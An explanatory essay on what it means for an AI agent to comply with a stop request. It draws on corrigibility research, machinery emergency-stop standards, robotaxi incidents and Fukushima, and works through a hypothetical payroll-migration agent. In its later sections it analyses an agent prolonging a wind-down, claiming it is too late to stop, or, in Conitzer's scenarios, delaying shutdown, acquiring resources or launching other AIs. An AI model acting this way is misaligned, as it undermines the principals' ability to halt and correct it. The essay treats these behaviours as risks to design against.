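# What complying with a stop request requires: halting, safe states and undoing started work

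## What a stop request can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools or machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to things like code, file systems, browsers and outside services, which lets them take actions that a chatbot can only describe. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A stop request is any instruction, button or signal the principal uses to tell the agent to stop a task or stop operating. How to comply is less obvious than it seems, because an agent that stops partway through a job usually leaves other things unfinished too.

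An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model, now usually a large language model, produces text, including requests for actions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out those requests. In Perez's example, the model requests that an email be sent, but no email leaves until the program that holds the account executes the request. A principal can therefore stop an agent whatever the model outputs, by revoking the agent's passwords or cutting its connections. The agent may also have started subagents, which are other agents or automated processes that work on pieces of the job, and these can be running elsewhere.

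### How much should stop

People use "stop" to mean at least four things. A principal can stop one action, such as deleting a file, and let the agent continue the task another way. Cancelling the task ends it but leaves the agent available for other tasks. Pausing the agent halts its work but keeps its memory and plan, so it can resume where it left off. Shutting the agent down ends its operation entirely.

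Some recent guidance treats these as points on a scale. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, by means that the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build a graded series of interventions, from throttling (slowing the agent down) and pausing, through isolation, to full termination. It treats reversal as a separate duty of whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, makes similar distinctions. Perez reports that it lists four measures: stopping a model from producing output, ending access to it, suspending a particular pattern of use, and shutting a system down.

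Even full termination stops only the agent. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system, from the model down to the power supply, and finds the same limit at all of them: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers the testing of agents, describes how this can happen. The agent may have delegated work, scheduled an action for later or launched an independent program. Instructions it saved or settings it changed can go on affecting other software after it stops. Stopping the agent can also trigger a new task. If a program is set to begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, someone has to disable that task before switching the agent off. Where a service must continue, *Safe AI Evaluation* requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops.

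### The half-finished building

The best-known statement of the difficulty is a short passage near the end of *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper on corrigible AI systems, meaning ones that cooperate when their creators try to correct them or turn them off. The paper is mostly about whether an agent would have reason to obey a shutdown button, but this passage is about what obeying would consist of. The paper suggests that for an agent that runs on a single computer and has hardly affected the outside world, obeying could mean saving its state to disk and turning off the power.

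Soares and colleagues then suppose that the agent has begun to construct a building. If it gives up control of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has started to build, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days after the signal. Soares and colleagues also distrust a rule that the agent must first dispose of anything dangerous, because they expect it to lead to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. An agent following this rule might, for example, delay stopping for a long time while it removed every danger it could find.

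They leave the question open, and their mathematics gets by without an answer. The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a last action, a₂. The programmers have already sorted the possible last actions with a test, Sh, which is true of those that constitute a shutdown and false of the rest. If someone has pressed the button, the agent's score for shutting down is

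U_S = c_high if Sh(a₂) is true, and c_low if it is false, where c_high > c_low.

Much of the paper is about how to set such scores so that the agent gains nothing by blocking or provoking the press. The paper takes the contents of Sh as given. A footnote calls this assumption of a ready-made shutdown specification "unrealistic", because defining safe shutdown is itself a hard problem.

The building example shows how much the assumption leaves unspecified. Suppose the agent's last action could be either to drop the controls of a crane or to lower the load and then switch off. If Sh is true of both, both score c_high, and the agent has no reason to prefer lowering the load. If Sh is true only of dropping the controls, the agent gets a lower score for lowering the load. Taking the building down over several days has to count as one action, because the model allows only one after the button is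 pressed. Soares and colleagues later allow more complicated scoring functions, which could rank one way of stopping above another, but somebody would still have to write the ranking.

The model is still adequate for its purpose, which is to study incentives, and Soares and colleagues say explicitly that they do not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also work with a single yes-or-no shutdown, because they think solving this restricted case is likely key to solving the general one. They write H = 0 for a human's request to shut down and S = 0 for the event that the system, along with any subagents, has shut down. An agent is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, that is, if making the request is certain to bring about the shutdown. The formula does not specify what shutting down involves.

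Other work also leaves open what a safe shutdown involves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, describes corrigible behaviour for cases where safe shutdown procedures are "already designed and ready to execute". The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) can ensure harmlessness by counting a state as safe only if the agent shuts down harmlessly in it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, attaches a shutdown instruction to each act. Perez points out that their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the transition to a safe state.

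*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with a request that may take any form, and makes the requirement relative to circumstances, since different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. That seems right, and it is about as close as this formal literature comes to practical cases like the building site. But the requirement is still to "shut down", and the paper doesn't define that verb.

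The definition seems to matter even when an agent has no wish to keep running. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an advanced AI the goal of being shut down, so that a system capable enough to escape control would use that capability to switch itself off. Conitzer still has to rule out some harmful ways of reaching the goal. The AI must not shut itself down by blowing up the world, nor may it first launch other powerful AI systems, for example to make sure that its own shutdown has succeeded.

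Carey and Everitt acknowledge in their closing discussion that the definition of shutdown has received only limited attention. Pulling the plug works for simple systems, but it may be dangerous for a system in charge of an electricity network and useless against one that has outsourced its work to other agents. They write that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. These two aims can conflict. For example, an agent with a load hanging from a crane has to keep influencing the world for another minute to hand over control responsibly.

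### Three readings of "stop"

The building passage contains two of the three main readings outright, and the third lies between them.

An *immediate halt* means that the agent takes no further action after the request, whatever state things are in. The harness can impose it without any help from the agent. It is also easy to check, since any later action is a breach.

On the second reading, the agent must first bring things to a *safe state*, in which they can be left unattended without causing harm. It keeps working after the request, but only on the steps that lead there, which are called its *wind-down*. The agent has to judge what is safe, and the principal has to let it keep its tools and permissions while it does so. An observer may have trouble telling a wind-down from disobedience, because the two can begin with the same steps.

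*Unwinding* means undoing the effects of work already started. Sometimes the agent can do this by *rollback*, which restores an earlier recorded state exactly, as a database does with an unfinished transaction. If an effect cannot be erased, the agent can use *compensation*, a new action that offsets the effect, as a refund offsets a charge. Both methods require someone to choose a *baseline*, the state of the world that the unwinding should restore or match. Unwinding can take as much work as the agent had already done, all of it after the principal asked for the work to end.

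How much an agent should stop doing is a separate question from how it should stop. A principal might cancel a task and want it undone, or shut an agent down and want everything left as it is, perhaps to preserve evidence.

### A payroll half moved

In a hypothetical case, a firm has told an agent to move its 1,000 staff payroll records from an old system to a new one, and the agent has moved 400. To keep the two systems consistent, it has locked the old one against changes. The old system still holds the originals of all 1,000 records, but it cannot pay anyone while locked, because a pay run writes to the records. The new system will automatically pay everyone whose record it holds. Six hours before wages are due, the head of payroll types "stop".

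If the agent halts immediately, the lock stays on. Six hours later the new system pays 400 people and the other 600 get nothing, unless someone notices the lock and has the authority to lift it. If someone lifts it in a hurry and pays all 1,000 from the old system, 400 people are paid twice. Pausing the agent has the same effect on the staff, because the pay run stays on schedule. But the head of payroll may have typed "stop" after seeing the agent write wrong bank details into the new records. Every further record would then send another person's wages to the wrong account, so the firm needs the copying to halt immediately. Even after it halts, the new system is still set to pay the first 400 people automatically.

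An agent that aims for a safe state would finish or discard the record in hand, cancel the new system's pay run, unlock the old system, and leave a note of how far it got. The payroll staff could then pay all 1,000 people the way they did last month. But during the few minutes this takes, the agent can still change the bank details of 1,000 people after someone wanted it stopped, and if an intruder has taken it over, the intruder controls these last steps. The agent could also reach a safe state by moving the remaining 600 records, so that all 1,000 are in the new system, checked and ready to pay, but that would mean completing the task it was told to stop.

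To unwind, the agent would delete the 400 records from the new system, restore the old system's settings and lift the lock. If that takes more than six hours, none of the 1,000 people will be paid on time, including the 400 who would have been after an immediate halt. Unwinding can cause problems even if it finishes in time. Suppose an employee changed her bank account in the new system after her record moved. Unwinding would erase the change, and her wages would go to an account she has closed. If the agent has already emailed 400 people about their new payslips, it can't recall the message and can only send a correction.

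The *stop cost* is the loss that stopping causes at a given moment, under a given reading of the request. In this example, there was none before the agent changed anything, but once the lock is on, it depends heavily on the reading. Carey and Everitt call an agent cautious if shutting it down never leaves the human with an expected utility below zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome. Whether the payroll agent meets that condition at record 400 depends on whether S = 0 stands for 600 people without wages or for an unlocked system and a note, which the head of payroll's one-word request leaves unclear.

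## Stopping at once: emergency stops and killed programs

A factory worker can tell a machine to stop by pressing a red button. An international standard has specified what that button must do since 1996. The current version is the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a person can trigger with a single action to avert or reduce danger to people, the machine or the work in progress.

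The emergency stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire. After someone presses the button, the machine stays stopped until a person resets it by hand. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate command. ISO also treats the button as a supplement to other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't install one in place of a saw's guard.

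The machine's dangerous movements must stop "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". This can require leaving some things switched on. One of ISO's examples is a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while a tool works on it. If the button cut the power to an electromagnetic chuck as well as to the tool, the piece could fly loose.

ISO also requires a design in which the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the effects, which is reasonable only if the designer has worked them out beforehand. Perez gives an example of how much can depend on a quick decision. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died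 ten days later. Perez does not say why nobody pressed it. But if people can fail to press a button that is generally safe, they will probably be even slower to press one whose effects they have to think through. However, stopping an escalator without cause can also injure the people on it.

Each emergency stop button should normally stop the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only part of the linked machinery where, for example, stopping all of it would create further hazards. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the stop controls on machines that work together can also stop related equipment if it would be dangerous for that equipment to keep running.

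ISO does not require an emergency stop on hand-held machines or on any machine where one would not reduce the risk. According to the European Union, an emergency stop may not reduce the risk if it doesn't make the machine stop any sooner or doesn't allow the special measures that the danger calls for. Simply cutting the power can also make things worse, as in a chemical process that needs constant cooling, so process plants shut down in a planned sequence instead.

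### Three ways to stop a motor

The companion standard on electrical equipment, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), usually cited as IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, the power to the motors goes off at once, and the machine coasts to a standstill or a mechanical brake slows it. In a category 1 stop, the control system uses the power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. In a category 2 stop, the control system brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on.

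Category 0 depends on the fewest parts working, but it isn't always the quickest way to stop a machine. A heavy blade can keep spinning for some time after its motor loses power, whereas a motor that still has power may be able to brake it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition of the emergency stop standard, allows either category 0 or category 1 in an emergency and leaves the choice to a risk assessment of the machine.

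It does not allow category 2. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* gives a normal production stop as an example, with power available to restart at any point. Eaton's *What's the difference between emergency stop and emergency switching off?* explains that the motor remains under speed or position control even at a standstill. The machine therefore stays still only while its control system works, and a fault in that system may be the reason someone pressed the button. For ordinary stops that leave the power on, the European Union requires monitoring to ensure the machine stays stopped.

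These categories carry over to agents fairly well. Revoking an agent's passwords in the middle of a job resembles category 0, and letting it complete a short wind-down first resembles category 1. A pause that leaves the session open and the passwords valid resembles category 2, so by the machine designers' reasoning it is the wrong stop for an emergency. The important difference is that an engineer sets up the controlled part of a machine's category 1 stop in advance, while an agent often has to work out the steps of its wind-down itself, when someone may have good reason to doubt its judgement.

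### Killing a program halfway

A sudden stop can interrupt software partway through an operation, even though software has no momentum. The programming language Java once had a command, Thread.stop, that abruptly stopped parts of a program.

A Java program can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share data. Programmers use locks to keep threads from interfering with one another. A thread takes a lock before it changes some data and releases it afterwards, and any other thread that needs that lock has to wait. Suppose a thread holds a lock while it moves €100 between two accounts, subtracting the money from one balance and then adding it to the other. Between the two steps the money is in neither account, but this does no harm because no other thread that uses the lock can read the balances until the transfer is complete.

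Thread.stop forced an error in the thread at whatever instruction it had reached. As the error ended the thread's work, Java released every lock the thread held. Other threads could then read the two balances with €100 missing, without any warning. The program might run for hours or days before the damage showed. Java's developers deprecated the command in 1998, advising programmers to stop using it. Since Java 20, released in 2023, calling it only produces an error message.

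Keeping the locks would not have solved the problem. Another command, Thread.suspend, paused a thread without releasing its locks, so any thread that needed one had to wait until the paused thread resumed. If the thread meant to resume it needed one of those locks first, both waited forever. The developers deprecated that command too.

The recommended alternative to killing a thread is to send it a stop request. Another thread sets a marker, and the running thread checks for it regularly, at points where its data are in order. When it finds the marker, it ends its own work. This avoids half-finished changes, but it works only if the thread checks the marker, and a faulty thread stuck in a loop may never reach the next check.

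An operator can still have the operating system kill the whole program, usually after asking it to exit and giving it limited time to do so. Unix-like systems have a kill signal that a program cannot intercept. The operating system takes back the program's memory, so the half-changed balances disappear along with all the threads that might have read them. But it can't clean up outside the machine, so messages the program has sent stay sent, and a lock it has placed on another system may remain.

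The payroll agent's lock on the old system raises the same difficulty. If the lock outlasts the agent's session, the staff can't run the old payroll. If the old system releases the lock when the session ends, nothing warns them that running it would pay 400 people twice. The kill might also come partway through record 401 and leave it with the code of an employee's new bank and the account number from her old one.

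### The San Francisco standstill

Standing still can be dangerous. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and these requests piled up.

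Waymo (2026), a filing to the state's utilities regulator, reports that a car that has sent a request waits until someone answers it, which usually happens promptly. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

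The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), is harsher. In it, the agency also speaks for the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. It reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also thinks its records miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

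The cars were waiting for permission to go on and nobody had told them to stop, so the episode doesn't show how they would respond to a stop request. But for the ambulance, the result was the same as if someone had ordered an immediate halt. A stationary car is in a safe state in a parking space but is an obstacle at a junction.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once either. SFMTA found that reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Waymo had to have the cars drive somewhere they could park, and then return to their depots in waves.

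Waymo's main technical remedy was to make its cars wait less. It can now mark an area as having lost power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. It has also added an internal alert for sudden surges in those requests. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing and agreed with officials that emergency services had been left to do too much of the work of removing disabled cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a new duty for companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials also gain the power to electronically order driverless cars to leave an area.

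A more abrupt failure followed in China on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reports that police blamed a system failure. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping their passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions no reported injuries but describes online videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stationary ones.

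### When to halt at once

The main advantage of an immediate halt over a wind-down is that it leaves the agent nothing to decide. This matters most when the principal is stopping the agent because its judgement has failed or an intruder controls it.

An immediate stop is also easy to verify from a log, although actions already sent complicate this slightly. If the agent orders a bank transfer one second before the request, the money may move one second after it. The harness can deal with this by refusing every new action after the request and listing those already sent, so that someone can check on them.

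Like a category 0 stop or the kill signal, an immediate halt works even on a malfunctioning system. It requires the harness to control every route by which the agent can act, including any subagents, and the principal should test that control before relying on it.

An immediate halt leaves running whatever the agent has already set going. By the machine designers' rules, "stop" would be a poor emergency stop for the payroll agent if it only froze the agent. The halt would create a new hazard by leaving the old system locked, and someone would have to step in to unlock it. The head of payroll would also have to think through all of this before typing "stop". The firm could improve the command by making it also block the new system's pay run. No wages would then go to the wrong accounts, but nobody would get paid until staff had unlocked the old system.

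Even with that improvement, the choice between halting at once and allowing a wind-down depends on how far the head of payroll trusts the agent at that moment. Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty or under an intruder's control, and D the harm it would then do during a wind-down. Let C be the expected harm from halting at once and leaving everything as it is. If a sound agent would wind down without causing any loss, halting at once is better when

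p × D > C.

Suppose a faulty agent would send all 1,000 people's wages to the wrong accounts, where they would be lost permanently. If each lost wage counts as 1 and each late wage as 0.1, D = 1,000. If nobody unlocks the old system in time, the halt makes 1,000 wages late, so C = 100, and halting at once is better if p is above 10%. But if the staff have a nine-in-ten chance of unlocking the old system and paying everyone from it within the six hours they have, C falls to 10 and the threshold to 1%.

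The figures are invented, but they show how much a firm gains from having people ready to take over, because it then loses less by halting an agent on a slight suspicion. A head of payroll who has just seen wrong bank details appear in the new records should put p far above either threshold and halt the agent at once. One who is stopping the move only because the finance director wants to wait until next month has no particular reason to distrust the agent, and should probably let it unlock the old system first.

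## Reaching a safe state before stopping

The safe state an agent should reach before stopping depends on the situation. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new system and has locked the old one. If the head of payroll tells it to stop six hours before wages are due, it should unlock the old system so that staff can use it to pay all 1,000 people. If the request comes an hour after the new system has paid 400 of them, staff could pay those 400 again through the old system, so the agent has to mark them as paid before unlocking it.

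The state an agent should reach before stopping also depends on what it can still do. Cruise (2024), a filing with California's utilities regulator, describes how the company's robotaxis responded to five grades of fault. With a harmless fault, a car carried on until the end of its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and went back for repair. After a more serious fault, it pulled over at the side of the road. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed down gradually while steering away from places like junctions, and if it had lost all of it, it braked in its lane. A car stopped in a traffic lane isn't safe, but a car that has lost its main driving system may have no better option, so Cruise's term for its target, "minimal risk condition", is more accurate than "safe state".

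### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

As Perez explains, an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. US process-safety rules therefore require companies to have written procedures for emergency shutdown. The procedures must state when a shutdown is required and assign it to qualified operators. Because the steps are written down, the operators don't have to work out their order during an emergency.

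Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that takes the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards that state, so a fault in the system tends to shut the plant down.

Perez notes that when a US court halts work because of an imminent danger, the order can't bar the workers needed to stop the operation safely. An agent that keeps its passwords so it can wind down its work is in a similar position, except that the agent itself may be the danger, and a court rarely has reason to think that of a plant's operators.

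Control rods can end a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and will melt if nothing carries that heat away. Splitting uranium and plutonium atoms leaves radioactive fragments that give off heat as they decay, long after the reaction has ended. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, this heat is typically about 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown. It may fall to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore gives off about 70 megawatts just after it stops and still about 10 megawatts a day later.

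A rough calculation can badly underestimate how long the cooling has to continue, and an operator who relied on it could turn the cooling off far too soon. In a classroom exercise, the handbook assumes that the heat halves every hour after the shutdown of a reactor that had been running at 120 megawatts. This gives about 2 kilowatts after 12 hours, but the handbook's own typical percentages imply at least 1.2 megawatts, almost 600 times as much.

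On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck Japan while three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running. The *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, reports that the control rods went in automatically. The earthquake had cut off outside power, but diesel generators started and kept the cooling going. Then a tsunami flooded the generators and the seawater pumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that the chain reaction was under control in all six reactors. But the operators could not remove the heat, and the fuel melted in the three reactors that had been running.

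The plant had separate equipment for normal operation, for returning to a safe state after an abnormal event, and for managing accidents. According to the IAEA, the flood caused failures in all three at once. The operators also lost many of the instruments for monitoring conditions inside the reactors.

TEPCO describes the three reactors as having "shut down safely" in response to the earthquake, which is true only of the chain reaction. To be in a safe state, they also had to reach cold shutdown, which TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* defines as reactor water below 100°C. On 16 December 2011, nine months after the earthquake, the Japanese authorities and TEPCO announced that the reactors had met the conditions for a "cold shutdown state". The IAEA notes that the government had defined this term specifically for Fukushima Daiichi, and that its definition differs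 from the agency's.

Ending an agent's session is quick, like inserting a reactor's control rods, but someone still has to deal with whatever the agent has set going. If the tools for doing that fail along with the agent, for example because both used the same account, the people who take over may be in the position of the operators at Fukushima, whose reactors had shut down but could not be cooled because the power had failed.

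### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had stepped into a San Francisco crossing against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what happened next and included the result in its filing.

The car hit the woman at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped 1.78 seconds later. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after first hitting her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the car's left rear tyre was on her legs by then.

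The car was following a safety routine. After a collision, its software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a notice to the US road safety regulator, explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how serious the collision seemed. This time, the car should have stayed still.

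Exponent traced the wrong choice to an error about where the woman was. To locate an impact, the software used its tracking of nearby objects from just before the collision. She was lying on the road, and the car's laser sensors could detect only one raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not treat it as a place to stop. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

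The car also began requesting guidance from Cruise's remote staff, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*. But it set off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping, too soon for anyone to reply. The Waymo cars at dark junctions, by contrast, waited too long, and no single rule about waiting for a human would have suited both cases.

The software never detected that the car was dragging someone. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. After about four seconds of movement, a monitor that checked the car for faults registered this as a malfunction and triggered an immediate stop.

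Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because other vehicles may hit a car that stays in the road. But moving the car was far more dangerous if the software was wrong about where the woman was. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without finding out what it was. Cruise recalled 950 units to change the software, and reported that with the new version the car would have stayed where it was.

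A collision, not a stop request, triggered the routine. An agent winding down at a principal's request could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by deleting the only remaining copy of some data in the belief that it is a half-copied duplicate.

### A test for whether a system can stop

The idea of being able to stop safely can be made precise. Let S be the set of safe states and H the set of harmful ones. A state x is stoppable within time T if some fixed stopping procedure, starting from x, takes the system into S within that time without passing through H. If x_π(t) is the state after the system has followed procedure π for time t, the condition is that for some fixed π and some t ≤ T,

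x_π(t) ∈ S, and x_π(s) ∉ H for every s from 0 to t.

"Fixed" means someone has settled the procedure before the request arrives. The procedure can contain conditions, such as "if a record is half copied, discard the copy", but the agent can't add steps of its own. Control engineers study similar conditions as reach-avoid problems.

Take a car whose stopping procedure is to brake in its lane. If it is travelling at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

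v·t + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², covers 10 metres before the brakes take effect and 40 metres afterwards, so it stops in 50 metres and 4.5 seconds. If a lorry is standing 60 metres ahead, the car is in a stoppable state for any T of at least 4.5 seconds. If the lorry is 45 metres ahead, the car isn't in a stoppable state and will hit the lorry at about 7 m/s. Doubling the speed to 40 m/s raises the stopping distance to 180 metres, more than three times as far. A designer can keep the car stoppable by limiting its speed so that it can stop within the range of its sensors.

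People have to supply S and H, and the test doesn't measure whether they chose well. If S includes every stationary car, the Waymo cars blocking junctions pass. Laws may not help, since the European Union's AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but doesn't define one. T matters as well. The Fukushima reactors were stoppable within seconds if S means the end of the chain reaction, but only while the cooling had power if S means cold shutdown.

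Exponent did this kind of calculation for the Cruise crash. To avoid hitting the woman by braking alone, the car would have had to request the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. At that moment it was travelling at 18.4 mph (about 8 m/s) and was 6.55 metres from the point of contact, and she had only just landed in its lane. The software began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, though earlier braking might have made it less severe.

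The car could have avoided dragging the woman by staying still after it stopped, until help came. But a program that applied the test to its own estimate of the situation would still have approved the pull-over, because in that estimate the woman was not under the car.

A stricter test deals with this by requiring a single procedure that works from every state the agent can't rule out. After the impact, the woman could have been beside the car or under it. Staying still was reasonable either way, but pulling over was acceptable only if she was clear of the car. But an agent can rarely rule out everything, and a car that refused to move whenever someone might be underneath would block the road after every bump. Designers therefore have to judge how likely each possibility is and how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistake could kill someone, moving should require much better evidence than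 staying still.

### When it is too late to stop

Beyond a certain point, stopping can do more harm than carrying on. Before every take-off, airline crews work out such a point, a speed called V1. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, the crew can abandon the take-off and stop within the distance available. If it fails later, they normally take off on the remaining power and deal with the problem in the air.

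Suppose an aircraft on a 2,500-metre runway speeds up at 2 m/s² and can brake at 3 m/s², and the crew takes two seconds to react, during which its speed stays constant. Abandoning the take-off at speed v uses up

v²/(2 × 2) + 2v + v²/(2 × 3)

metres of runway. At 75 m/s this comes to 2,494 metres, so the aircraft just stops in time. At 80 m/s it comes to 2,827 metres, and the aircraft runs off the end at about 44 m/s, or 160 km/h. These figures are invented, and real calculations also allow for things like wind and a wet surface, but they show how quickly the chance to stop can disappear.

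V1 also has to be high enough for the aircraft to continue its take-off safely after losing an engine. If no speed meets both conditions, the aircraft is too heavy for the runway, and the crew must reduce its weight or use a longer runway. Meeting both conditions ensures that if an engine fails at any point in the take-off, the crew can either stop or fly away safely.

The payroll agent can pass a similar point. Suppose wages are due in 30 minutes. Getting the old system ready to pay everyone would take 40 minutes, but moving the last 600 records would take 10. Finishing the move is the only way to pay everyone on time, if the new records are correct. If the head of payroll stopped the agent because those records are wrong, the agent should leave the move unfinished, since it is better to pay wages late than to lose them.

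An agent that says after a stop request that it is too late to stop should not get the benefit of the doubt that a flight crew does. The crew uses the aircraft's weight and the runway's length to calculate V1, the speed beyond which it should not abort the take-off, before it has an unfinished take-off to protect. The agent is judging a task it has already started. Even trained people find it hard to break off. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon an unstable landing approach, as required, only about 3% of the time. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide in advance when it is too late to stop, or at least confirm that the agent has reached that point.

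### Acting after being told to stop

During a wind-down, the agent must judge which state is safe, how certain it needs to be that it has reached that state, and when to give up trying to reach it. An agent that values its task also has an incentive to prolong the wind-down, but problems can arise even when the agent's only goal is to stop.

Conitzer proposes an agent of this kind, an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would be enough to break out of it. A button that shuts the AI down is placed between the inner sandbox and a much stronger outer one. The AI pursues its secondary goal of being useful unless it is capable enough to break out of the inner sandbox, in which case it presses the button and stops.

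An AI that can shut itself down might delay doing so, and people may not like what it does in the meantime. Conitzer suggests that it could first make major changes to the world, either to make its plan less likely to fail or to prepare backup plans. If it was still running after pressing the shutdown button, the AI might press it again and again, or acquire large amounts of resources to make sure the press had worked. These precautions, like launching other AIs to confirm the shutdown, slightly raise the chance of success, so an agent that cares only about success has no reason to skip any of them.

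The payroll agent could do something similar on a smaller scale. After unlocking the old system, it might test the lock again, copy the whole payroll database in case the unlocking had damaged it, and then start a subagent to watch the pay run overnight. Each step sounds careful, but the agent would have made an extra copy of 1,000 people's bank details and left another process running.

Conitzer also describes a more ordinary cause of delay, which is training an AI to complete every objective it receives. If developers tell such an AI to shut down or, failing that, to do some other job, it may do the job as well as it can before shutting down. More speculatively, an AI that expects similar AIs to reason as it does might help them shut down before doing so itself, on the theory that they would then do the same for it. Conitzer admits this may seem fanciful, but expects people to misjudge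 how advanced AI systems think.

Rewording an AI's goal can only partly ensure that it stops safely. An AI whose goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is to be shut down might find a destructive way to achieve that. Conitzer proposes giving the AI the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. He also wants the AI to do this "gracefully and quickly", but concedes that such things are hard to specify precisely. These two requirements may not conflict much for an AI that only answers questions from inside a sandbox, but an AI in the middle of moving a payroll takes longer to stop gracefully.

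Even a graceful shutdown could do harm if it came late enough. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, a powerful AI tries for years to reach its shutdown button and then succeeds, after people have come to depend on its work. The scheme also relies on developers to stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down, and it isn't obvious that they would.

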